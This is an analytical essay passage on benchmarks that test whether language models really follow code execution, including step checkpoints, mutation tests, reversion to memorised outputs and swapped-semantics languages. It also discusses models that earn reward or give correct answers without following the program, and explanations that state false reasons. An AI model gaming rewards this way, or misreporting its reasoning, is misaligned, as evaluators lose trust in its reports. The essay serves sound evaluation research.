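Qin and colleagues measured how much of each program their model got right before its first mismatch. After training, the average was 55.08%, so at most 55.08% of replies can have matched all the way through. The model predicted 82.57% of outputs correctly on average over the three benchmarks. At least 27% of replies therefore had a correct output despite a mismatch, which is about a third of the correct outputs. Some of these replies may contain no false value, because a mismatch may only mean that the model divided a block differently. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with their claim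 that the reward can "completely resolve" the problem of models earning rewards without following the program.

### Predicting every line

Meta trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write out the whole run, as *CWM* (2025) describes. Its training data included the execution traces of more than 120 million Python functions. The model writes the line that runs next, then the variables, then the next line, until the function returns. For `sum_even` and the list [1, 2, 3, 4], the first two passes through the loop would look roughly like this:

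| Line that runs | Change in the variables |
|---|---|
| `total = 0` | `total` is 0 |
| `for n in nums` | `n` is 1 |
| `if n % 2 == 0` | none |
| `for n in nums` | `n` is 2 |
| `if n % 2 == 0` | none |
| `total += n` | `total` is 2 |

This format lets software check control flow and data flow separately. The model would get the control flow wrong if it wrote `total += n` while `n` was 1, and the data flow wrong if it wrote the right line but gave `total` as 3.

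On CRUXEval, the model got 88.0% of outputs, 96.9% of variable states and 96.5% of lines right. Both step scores are higher than the output score, so subtracting either from the output score would give a negative share of lucky answers. A mistake near the end of a run can make the output wrong even when almost every earlier state is correct.

An early mistake has the opposite effect on the average. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) tested Meta's model on programs that repeatedly rearrange the values of five variables. The model usually failed by writing a wrong next line, which made every later state wrong. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. When Rahmani supplied the correct next line each time, the model got the final state right in 90% of the 128-step runs. An average over all steps counts one such slip dozens of times, so the first mismatch is more informative. Software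 can find that mismatch exactly, whereas pairs of physicists agreed on the exact first false step only 43% of the time.

Complete records are also long. Rahmani found that even short functions could exhaust the model's token limit if they looped many times or processed a string character by character. Strings were a weak point in general, making up 46% of CRUXEval's outputs but 73% of the model's wrong predictions.

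### Questions about the middle of a run

Testers can ask a model about selected moments in a run instead of having it record the whole run. Gao and colleagues did this in CoRE, the benchmark on which GPT-5 predicted outputs far better than intermediate values. They had seven models write 7,308 solutions to 1,044 programming problems. They discarded solutions that failed the tests, had too little branching or resembled another solution too closely. After a human check, 255 solutions to 60 problems remained. Five models read execution traces and wrote 243 questions about intermediate values, and experts checked the questions. One example question given to these models was what value a line assigns to `arr[1]` in the second pass of a loop.

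When GPT-5 answered directly, it scored 95.44% on individual solutions and 84.62% under the strict rule that every output for a problem must be right. Gao and colleagues call such differences a "robustness gap". But if GPT-5 made independent mistakes on 4.56% of solutions, it would get all four or so right on about 82% of the problems, so its strict score could arise without any special difficulty with unfamiliar code.

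CoRE also has a joint score. A problem scores zero if any output is wrong, and otherwise it scores the share of its intermediate questions that the model answered correctly. Dividing the joint score by the strict output score shows how well a model answered those questions on problems where all its outputs were right.

| Model, with written reasoning | All outputs right (%) | Intermediate answers right, all problems (%) | Intermediate answers right where all outputs were right (%) |
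|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.91 | 64.93 | 63.4 |
| o3 | 82.42 | 67.60 | 65.8 |
| Claude 4.5 | 68.13 | 64.23 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.84 | 64.76 | 64.7 |

The last two columns are almost the same, so models that got all the outputs right on a problem were no better than usual at its intermediate questions. Models may predict outputs without tracking the values, as Gao and colleagues believe, or there may be something wrong with the questions. With written reasoning, seven of the eight models scored between 63% and 68% on the intermediate questions, although their strict output scores ranged from 34% to 88%. This could happen if about a third of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. The strict scores are also all multiples of 1/91, which doesn't fit a set of 60 problems.

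*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), published in October 2026, asks about longer runs. Its 400 cases come from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly contest solutions. Each case has four tasks, and the model does each one in a fresh session without tools. One of the programs, in condensed form, has this loop:

```python
zeros = ones = answer = 0
for ch in s:
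    if ch == "0":
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    answer += ones
```

The short input is "00110", and the long one is "01" repeated 501 times. The table shows the four tasks for this program, followed by the scores over all 400 cases for three of the seven model settings.

| Task | Correct result in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off (%) |
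|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, shorter run | 9 | 93.0 | 91.5 | 46.2 |
| Output, longer run | 251,502 | 77.0 | 71.0 | 32.9 |
| Variables inside the loop | `answer` 63,250, `ones` 500 | 65.5 | 52.8 | 7.8 |
| Variables after the loop | `answer` 251,502, `ones` 2 | 63.5 | 39.8 | 12.6 |

In this study, subtracting does give a valid minimum, because each case has one output and one set of variables after the loop. The strongest setting got 308 of the longer outputs right but only 254 of the sets of variables. So in at least 54 cases, it gave the right output in one session and a wrong value in another. These outputs need not have been lucky guesses, because a model can work out the output and still get a less important variable wrong, and the questions about variables require several correct values at once.

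Thirty of the cases use one routine from NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, and no setting got any of their variable questions right. Without these cases, the strongest setting's scores on the two variable tasks rise to 70.8% and 68.6%. The longer inputs can also lead to other branches and larger numbers than the shorter ones, so the researchers don't attribute the drop from 93.0% to 77.0% to length alone.

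### What exact comparison misses

StepCodeReasoner has no checkpoints inside loops, and Wang and colleagues exclude programs that print more than ten lines. Both restrictions are meant to keep the text short, but much of a program's computation happens in loops. For `sum_even`, the checkpoints would print a total of 0 before the loop and 6 after it. The second value is the output, so checking it adds nothing. Qin and colleagues also treat an outermost loop as a single block.

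The required format also causes problems. In the October 2026 study, 11% of the completed replies broke the format rules. The graders accepted 276 of these because they contained the right answer, but a stricter program would have rejected them. Formats also change how well models perform. Meta's model predicted 94.3% of CRUXEval outputs when it reasoned freely and 87.7% when it wrote out every line, while StepCodeReasoner, which had trained with checkpoints, did better when it used them. The check applies to what a model writes when it has to list values, and its ordinary explanations may contain different mistakes. For example, GraniteCode might have written "aa" if it had been asked for the joined letters.

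A model can also skip steps and still reason soundly. In the loop above, each "01" adds a predictable amount, and after *k* repeats `answer` equals *k*(*k* + 1). A model that uses this formula can calculate 501 × 502 = 251,502 without going through 1,002 passes. A checker that requires every line would wrongly fail this explanation. The pattern also gives the value inside the loop after 250 repeats and one more "0": 250 × 251 + 500 = 63,250. So even a correct intermediate value doesn't show that the model simulated the run.

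Ordinary explanations are harder to check because someone has to turn the prose into claims that software can test. *VeryTrace* (2026) uses a language model to list each step's claim, the earlier facts it depends on and any calculation in computable form. But the model can misread the text or correct its errors without saying so. If the explanation says the first letters are "an" and the model records "aa", it has excused the error as a lenient rater would. Asking a model to judge the steps directly isn't reliable either. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged intermediate values correctly only 72.6% of the time.

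To give their model examples in plain language, Meta's researchers had another model rewrite execution traces as prose. They discarded rewrites that ended in the wrong output, but checking only the output could miss a false statement in the middle of a rewrite.

Finally, a model can state correct values but give a false reason for them. The claim that `sum_even` adds every second item would pass both the checkpoints and a line-by-line check on [1, 2, 3, 4]. The model may also not have used its stated explanation to reach its answer, as the editing tests by Somov and colleagues suggest.

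Some false reasons can be tested by asking a different question. *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) asks a model which lines run for a given input, then asks it to change the input to reach a branch that didn't run. On `sum_even` with [1, 3], the line `total += n` never runs, but a model that treats the function as summing every second item would predict that it runs for the 3. Software can check both answers, accepting any new input that reaches the branch. Hasanov and colleagues tested 13 models on 445 such pairs and found that doing well on one task didn't guarantee doing well on both together.

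### Dividing the work between software and raters

For *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, people looked for the first point where each explanation differed from the actual run. Software can do this when the model states its values in order. It can also check the output, the branches taken and the number of passes through a loop, and its accuracy doesn't drop after many similar replies. In most cases, a person still has to explain why the reasoning went wrong. An interpreter can show that "an" should be "aa", but not whether the model misread the code or made a copying mistake.

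People also need to judge whether a stated reason is true of the program, whether the explanation leaves out a step the reader needs, and whether the prose agrees with the values beside it. They could do this more carefully if software had already checked the arithmetic. For example, each model could write its usual explanation followed by a list of values. Software would mark the list, and raters would read the prose without seeing the marks. The raters should receive some explanations whose values failed the check, because if all the values had passed, they would know the numbers were right and might become too lenient about the reasons.

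## Changing the program and asking again

Raters and interpreters can both check what a model writes about a run. A behavioural test ignores the explanation and instead changes the program and asks the model again. If the rewritten program does the same thing, a model that follows the program should still predict the right output. If the edit changes the output, the model's answer should change to match. An interpreter can confirm the right output for every version, so these tests need no raters.

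### Five rewrites that keep the output

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska used five semantics-preserving mutations, which are small edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. They illustrated these mutations on a version of the even-numbers function.

| Mutation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | `sum = 0` | `uoWIfiQc = 0` |
| Mirror a comparison | `if n % 2 == 0` | `if 0 == n % 2` |
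| Swap if and else | if even, add `n`; else add 0 | if not even, add 0; else add `n` |
| Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop | `for n in nums` | `while i < len(nums)`, with `n = nums[i]` |
| Partly unroll a loop | the loop makes every pass | the loop stops early and a copy of its body makes the last pass |

The fifth is the least obvious. Without the branch that adds 0, the unrolled function looks like this:

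```python
def f(nums):
    sum, i = 0, 0
    while i < len(nums) - 1:   # one pass fewer than before
        n = nums[i]
        if n % 2 == 0:
            sum += n
        i += 1
    if len(nums) > i:          # the last pass, written out
        n = nums[i]
        if n % 2 == 0:
            sum += n
        i += 1
    return sum
```

On [1, 2, 3, 4], the loop handles 1, 2 and 3, and the copy below it adds the 4. The output is still 6.

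For each mutation, the researchers picked suitable statements at random and created up to two new versions of each program, with no more than one mutation in each version. They ran the new versions to confirm that the outputs were the same. The models then got the usual prompt and, if they supported it, up to five rounds of feedback.

A small change to a program can make a small model give a wrong answer. In one example, Qwen2.5-Coder and SemCoder had both correctly worked out that `minimumPossibleSum` returns 1 when `n` and `target` are 1, though Qwen2.5-Coder needed two attempts. After the researchers renamed the variable `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`, both models got the output wrong. The paper reports that five rounds of feedback did not help either model, although elsewhere it says that SemCoder can't take feedback.

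### Stable averages, changing answers

In the 2025 results, average accuracy barely changed. No model lost more than eight percentage points under any single mutation on either benchmark. SemCoder predicted 48.0% of the LiveCodeBench outputs correctly before renaming and 49.0% after.

SemCoder's averages were close in the two conditions, but it was often right about different programs. It got 71.6% of programs right in at least one condition. If each program had a single renamed version, SemCoder was right both times on 48.0 + 49.0 − 71.6 = 25.4% of programs, so it kept only 53% of its original correct answers. A second renamed version would give it another chance to be right and raise the 71.6%, so the share it kept could be as high as about 78%. Changing one name therefore made SemCoder lose between a fifth and a half of its original correct answers. Chance variation between runs is an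 unlikely cause, since SemCoder ran at temperature 0.

The 2026 tables report how many programs a model got right *only* after a mutation, as a share of all programs in the benchmark.

| Model | Original LiveCodeBench (%) | Gained by renaming | Gained by unrolling | Gained by any mutation | Gained by any mutation, CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemCoder | 48.0 | 23.6 | 4.0 | 36.5 | 14.9 |
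| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6 | 19.8 | 3.1 | 29.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5 | 10.2 | 2.3 | 14.8 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.5 |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska treat large gains as a sign that a model relies on how code is written. That is reasonable for SemCoder, but gains can also come from extra attempts. A model that accepts feedback gets up to 55 attempts at one output across the original program and its ten mutated versions. Some gains would occur even if the researchers had sent the original program eleven times, and they did not run that comparison. A model that already gets everything right can't gain anything, so the zeros for Gemini 3 on LiveCodeBench don't show whether it is stable.

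The gains also don't match the expert labels. SemCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder had the lowest shares of lucky correct answers among the six older models, but they gained the most. Half of Mistral's correct answers had flawed explanations, yet it gained only 12.7 points in 2025. A model needs some skill to get a second version of a program right, so the measure reflects both skill and instability.

### The fall under loop unrolling

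In the 2026 paper, unrolling loops sharply lowers even the strongest models' scores on LiveCodeBench. Gemini 3 drops from 100.0% to 29.6% and GPT-5.2 from 97.1% to 29.0%, although raters had found a flaw in only one of each model's explanations. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that closed models "remain fragile" when someone restructures a program, with drops of up to 70%.

An older result casts doubt on this. In their slides from May 2025, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska gave Qwen2.5-Coder a score of 60.0% under unrolling, two points below its original score. In 2026 the same model gets 18.4%, though its accuracy on the original programs is almost the same as before. The three 2026 results have something else in common:

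| Model | Original (%) | Unrolled (%) | Unrolled score divided by original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 29.6 | 0.296 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 29.0 | 0.299 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6 | 18.4 | 0.294 |

All three models kept the same three tenths of their score when loops were unrolled. If unrolled loops were hard to follow, a 7-billion-parameter model would probably lose more of its score than GPT-5.2. The simplest explanation is that only about 30% of the programs had an unrolled version and the rest counted as failures. This is an inference, because the paper neither gives this explanation nor reports how many programs could be unrolled.

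The method makes it plausible that many programs had no unrolled version. Some have no loop statement, including the one-line `isAcronym`. The unrolling step works on `while` loops, so a program with a `for` loop would first need converting, which would break the limit of one mutation per version. The 2026 scores are a "percentage of distinct programs". If that means all 479, Gemini 3 got 142 unrolled programs right, GPT-5.2 got 139 and Qwen2.5-Coder got 88. If exactly 142 programs had an unrolled version, Gemini 3 would have scored 100%, GPT-5.2 97.9% and Qwen2.5-Coder 62.0%, each within a point of its original accuracy. The 60.0% from 2025 would also make sense if the 2025 version had left out programs that couldn't be unrolled.

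This reading removes most of the contrast between the labels and the mutation results for unrolling. The 2026 scores for the other structural mutations probably need the same correction, since a program without an `else` has no branches to swap. Anyone with the list of mutated programs could check this in a few minutes.

### Renamed variables and two chances

Nearly every program has a variable to rename, so missing versions can't explain much here. GPT-5.2 scored 98.5% under renaming, which means at least 472 of the 479 programs had a renamed version.

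GPT-5.2 got 465 of the original programs right and 472 of the renamed ones, gaining ten and losing three. Random names shouldn't make code easier, so with one renamed version per program, the gains and losses should be about equal. We would expect more gains than losses if a program counted as correct when *either* of its two renamed versions was, although a difference this small could also be due to chance. The paper doesn't state its rule for counting a renamed program as correct.

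Two chances should have helped Gemini 3 as well, but its score fell from 100.0% to 68.1%, so it failed on at least 146 programs that had a renamed version. Counting can't explain this drop. At least two other explanations are possible, but both are conjecture.

Gemini 3 may have memorized the original items, which were public before its release, and an odd variable name may have disrupted its recall. But GPT-5.2 was also released after the benchmark and lost only three programs. Renaming one variable also leaves the code readable, and a model that could soundly explain 478 of the originals should be able to handle the renamed versions.

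The other possibility is a technical fault, such as replies that ran out of time. The CRUXEval results give this some support. Gemini 3 missed 23.2% of the original functions and recovered 14.4 percentage points after renaming, while GPT-5.2 missed 14.0% and recovered only 3.6 points. Meaningless names seem unlikely to help a strong model with well over half of its failures, but a fresh request would recover many replies that had been lost. The fault can't have affected every run, though, since Gemini 3 answered all 479 original LiveCodeBench programs correctly. The raw replies would show whether Gemini 3 gave wrong values on the renamed programs or no values.

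Until someone checks, the 68.1% figure is weak evidence about Gemini 3's understanding. It also doesn't contradict the labels, because the raters read explanations of only the original programs.

### Edits that change the output

Rewrites that keep the behaviour miss one important kind of error. A model that treats the even-numbers function as adding every second item would look perfectly robust, because the input stays the same and it would still answer 6 after any of the five mutations.

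Yang and colleagues instead kept only edits that changed the output. Among these, they chose the edit whose run covered the set of lines most similar to the original's, which keeps the edited program about as hard as the original. In the even-numbers function, changing `n % 2 == 0` to `n % 2 == 1` would make the function add the odd numbers and return 4. A model that still answers 6 has given the output of the original program, which the researchers call *reversion*. This is more informative than an ordinary wrong answer because it shows which program the answer fits.

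To separate familiarity from difficulty, they compared the common list functions with functions that no model is likely to have seen, assembled at random from a small set of building blocks. Each model answered every item five times.

| Model | Common, original (%) | Common, edited (%) | Reversion on common, edited (%) | Random, original (%) | Random, edited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 91.7 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 45.8 | 45.5 |
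| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 94.1 | 58.7 | 29.7 | 61.6 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 80.1 | 16.0 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| QwQ 32B | 100.0 | 95.7 | 3.0 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| o3-mini | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.5 |

Editing the random functions, which serve as the control, made almost no difference, so the edits themselves don't make programs much harder to predict. DeepSeek-Coder 33B lost 54 points on the common functions because the edited versions no longer did what such functions normally do. The problem was worse with longer functions, and on common functions of around 15 lines the model reverted 77% of the time.

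The Oxford study also included Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, and raters found its explanations sound for about nine in ten correct predictions. The model's 29.7% reversion rate doesn't refute those labels, because it was measured on different programs. But it shows that the model often answers from expectation when a program looks familiar, and the model may do the same on an unedited program even when its explanation is sound.

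GPT-4o also reverted to some extent on contest solutions written after its training data ended, giving the original program's output for 8.6% of the edited programs. When shown the originals, it gave the edited version's output 3.7% of the time. It can't have memorised these solutions, but they use patterns found in older contest code.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues showed models both versions of a program and asked which one they were more confident about, without mentioning that one was edited. The models chose the original 79% to 99% of the time for common functions and about half the time for random ones. Even o3-mini, which almost never made a mistake on either version, chose the original 97.4% of the time, so a model can evidently recognise a familiar program and still follow an edited version of it.

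A model that reverts may have recalled an output without tracking any values, or it may have missed the edit and carefully followed the original program. Both give the same wrong answer, so reversion alone doesn't show which happened.

### Changing what the symbols mean

A more drastic test changes the language but leaves the code looking normal. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote formal rules for a small language based on C and put them in the prompt with each program. In their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, the model had to predict the final value of every variable.

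In one variant the rules swap familiar meanings, so that `+` subtracts, `-` adds and `<` means "greater than". In another, the operators and keywords become characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which hardly any training text contains. The swapped version sets the rules against habit, while the strange script takes the habit away. On 162 programs that the researchers adapted by hand, with random variable names, several models scored as follows under one of the two rule notations:

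| Model | Usual meanings (%) | Unfamiliar symbols (%) | Swapped meanings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 94 | 97 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 94 | 79 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 82 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 84 | 41 |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked to reason step by step | 78 | 38 | 2 |

All of these models except Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with symbols they had rarely seen than with familiar symbols that meant something else. Most models scored close to 100% when matching individual rules to descriptions in English, so being unable to read the rules was not the main problem. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help with swapped meanings. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 26% to 78% under the usual rules but left it at 2% under the swapped ones.

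On the list functions, OpenAI's o3-mini handled edited Python almost perfectly, but it got only 41% here. Following an unexpected program in a known language and following unexpected rules seem to be different skills, and predicting the output of ordinary Python needs only the first.

Final-state scores exaggerate the failure because one mistake at any step makes the final answer wrong. The median program in this set takes 20 steps. A model that makes independent mistakes on 1.2% of steps finishes 20 steps correctly 79% of the time (0.988²⁰), which is GPT-5-mini's score. GPT-5-mini could therefore have applied the new rules at nearly every step and used the original ones only occasionally. Occasional mistakes can't explain GPT-4o-mini's score of 2%. The notation for the rules also affects scores considerably. With swapped meanings, QwQ 32B scored 71% under one set of rules and 7% under the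 other, more detailed set.

Every model scored lower on longer programs. On randomly generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 69% to 26% when the meanings were swapped. Even with the usual meanings, it had lost almost a third of its score to length and nesting, so Thimmaiah and colleagues were measuring how well models handle long, nested programs as well as how well they follow the rules.

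### Testing the explanation on a new question

None of these tests uses the written reasoning. *Detection Is Not Enough*, from October 2026, uses it by treating a written solution as a small program that can be run on new numbers. The experiments use school mathematics problems and Llama 2 7B, a weak model by current standards.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. Every equation is true, but the plan makes no sense and the right answer is 18. Software then replaced the numbers with variables, changed the price to $5 and reran the steps, which gave 5 × 41 = 205. The model answered the new question from scratch and got 450, so the probe *refutes* the solution. If the two numbers had matched, the probe would have *supported* it.

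The method's two sets of results measure different things. On 1,500 training problems, software compared the result of the rerun steps with the *true* answer to the altered question. Steps from correct solutions gave that answer 77.9% of the time, and steps from wrong solutions 7.2%. On 847 test problems, the result was compared with the *model's own* new answer, which would be necessary if the true answer were unknown.

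| First answer | Supported | Refuted | Share refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 146 | 122 | 45.5% |
| Wrong | 95 | 484 | 83.6% |

The probe therefore rejected almost half of the correct solutions, mainly because the model got only 28.6% of the altered questions right. When a correct solution predicts the right new answer but the model answers the altered question wrong, the mismatch counts against the solution. Support is better evidence than refutation. It was 3.3 times as common for correct solutions as for wrong ones, and it raised the chance that a solution was correct from 31.6% to 60.6%. Refutation was only 1.8 times as common for wrong solutions as for correct ones.

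The probe also has the opposite weakness, since it supported 95 wrong solutions. If a model misreads the altered question in the same way as the original, its steps and its new answer agree, and the probe supports the wrong solution.

In the remaining 22.1% of correct solutions, the steps didn't give the true new answer. Some of these solutions were probably lucky, but others may have failed because the software linked a number to the wrong quantity, so 22.1% is not a measured rate of lucky answers.

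The test could work better with code, since an interpreter supplies the true output for any new input. The list [2, 4, 1, 3] would test the "every second item" claim, because the claim predicts 7 and the program returns 6. If the model answers 7, it is probably using its explanation. If it answers 6, the explanation is still false, but the model isn't using it on this list. We would learn little from any other answer. Someone would first have to turn the explanation into a prediction, which is harder than extracting equations from a sum.

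### Why one answer stays out of reach

Behavioural tests are good at showing what a model tends to do, such as DeepSeek-Coder 33B's habit of giving the old output after a common function has been edited. Reading explanations could not have established this as clearly. But the result describes a large set of answers, and it is harder to tell how the model reached any one of them.

Asking again starts a new computation, so the second answer can't establish how the model reached the first. The model may follow the original program and then make a mistake on the rewritten one, or recall the first output and work out the second. Suppose a model followed the program for 60 out of 100 correct answers. After a rewrite that keeps the program's behaviour, it is right again on 95% of those 60 and on half of the other 40. It is then right both times in 57 + 20 = 77 cases, but in 20 of those (26%) it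 had not followed the original program. It is wrong the second time in 23 cases, including three where it had followed the original.

Adding more rewrites may do little to show whether the model reasoned soundly, because its guesses may not be independent. As with repeated runs of the same item, a model can be right every time by remembering the answer or by misunderstanding the program in a way that still gives the right output for that input. Changing the input exposes the misunderstanding and often the memorization, but the tester then learns how the model handles a different question.

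The Oxford data could support a more useful comparison. Raters judged the explanations flawed for 102 of Llama 3.2's correct predictions and sound for 83, and the researchers also have the model's predictions for the mutated versions of the programs. If flawed explanations tend to accompany guesses, the 102 predictions should become wrong after renaming more often than the 83. If both groups become wrong equally often, the ratings measure how well Llama explains programs and are weak evidence of how it predicts outputs. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report the ratings and the mutation results separately, so nobody outside the study can make this comparison yet.
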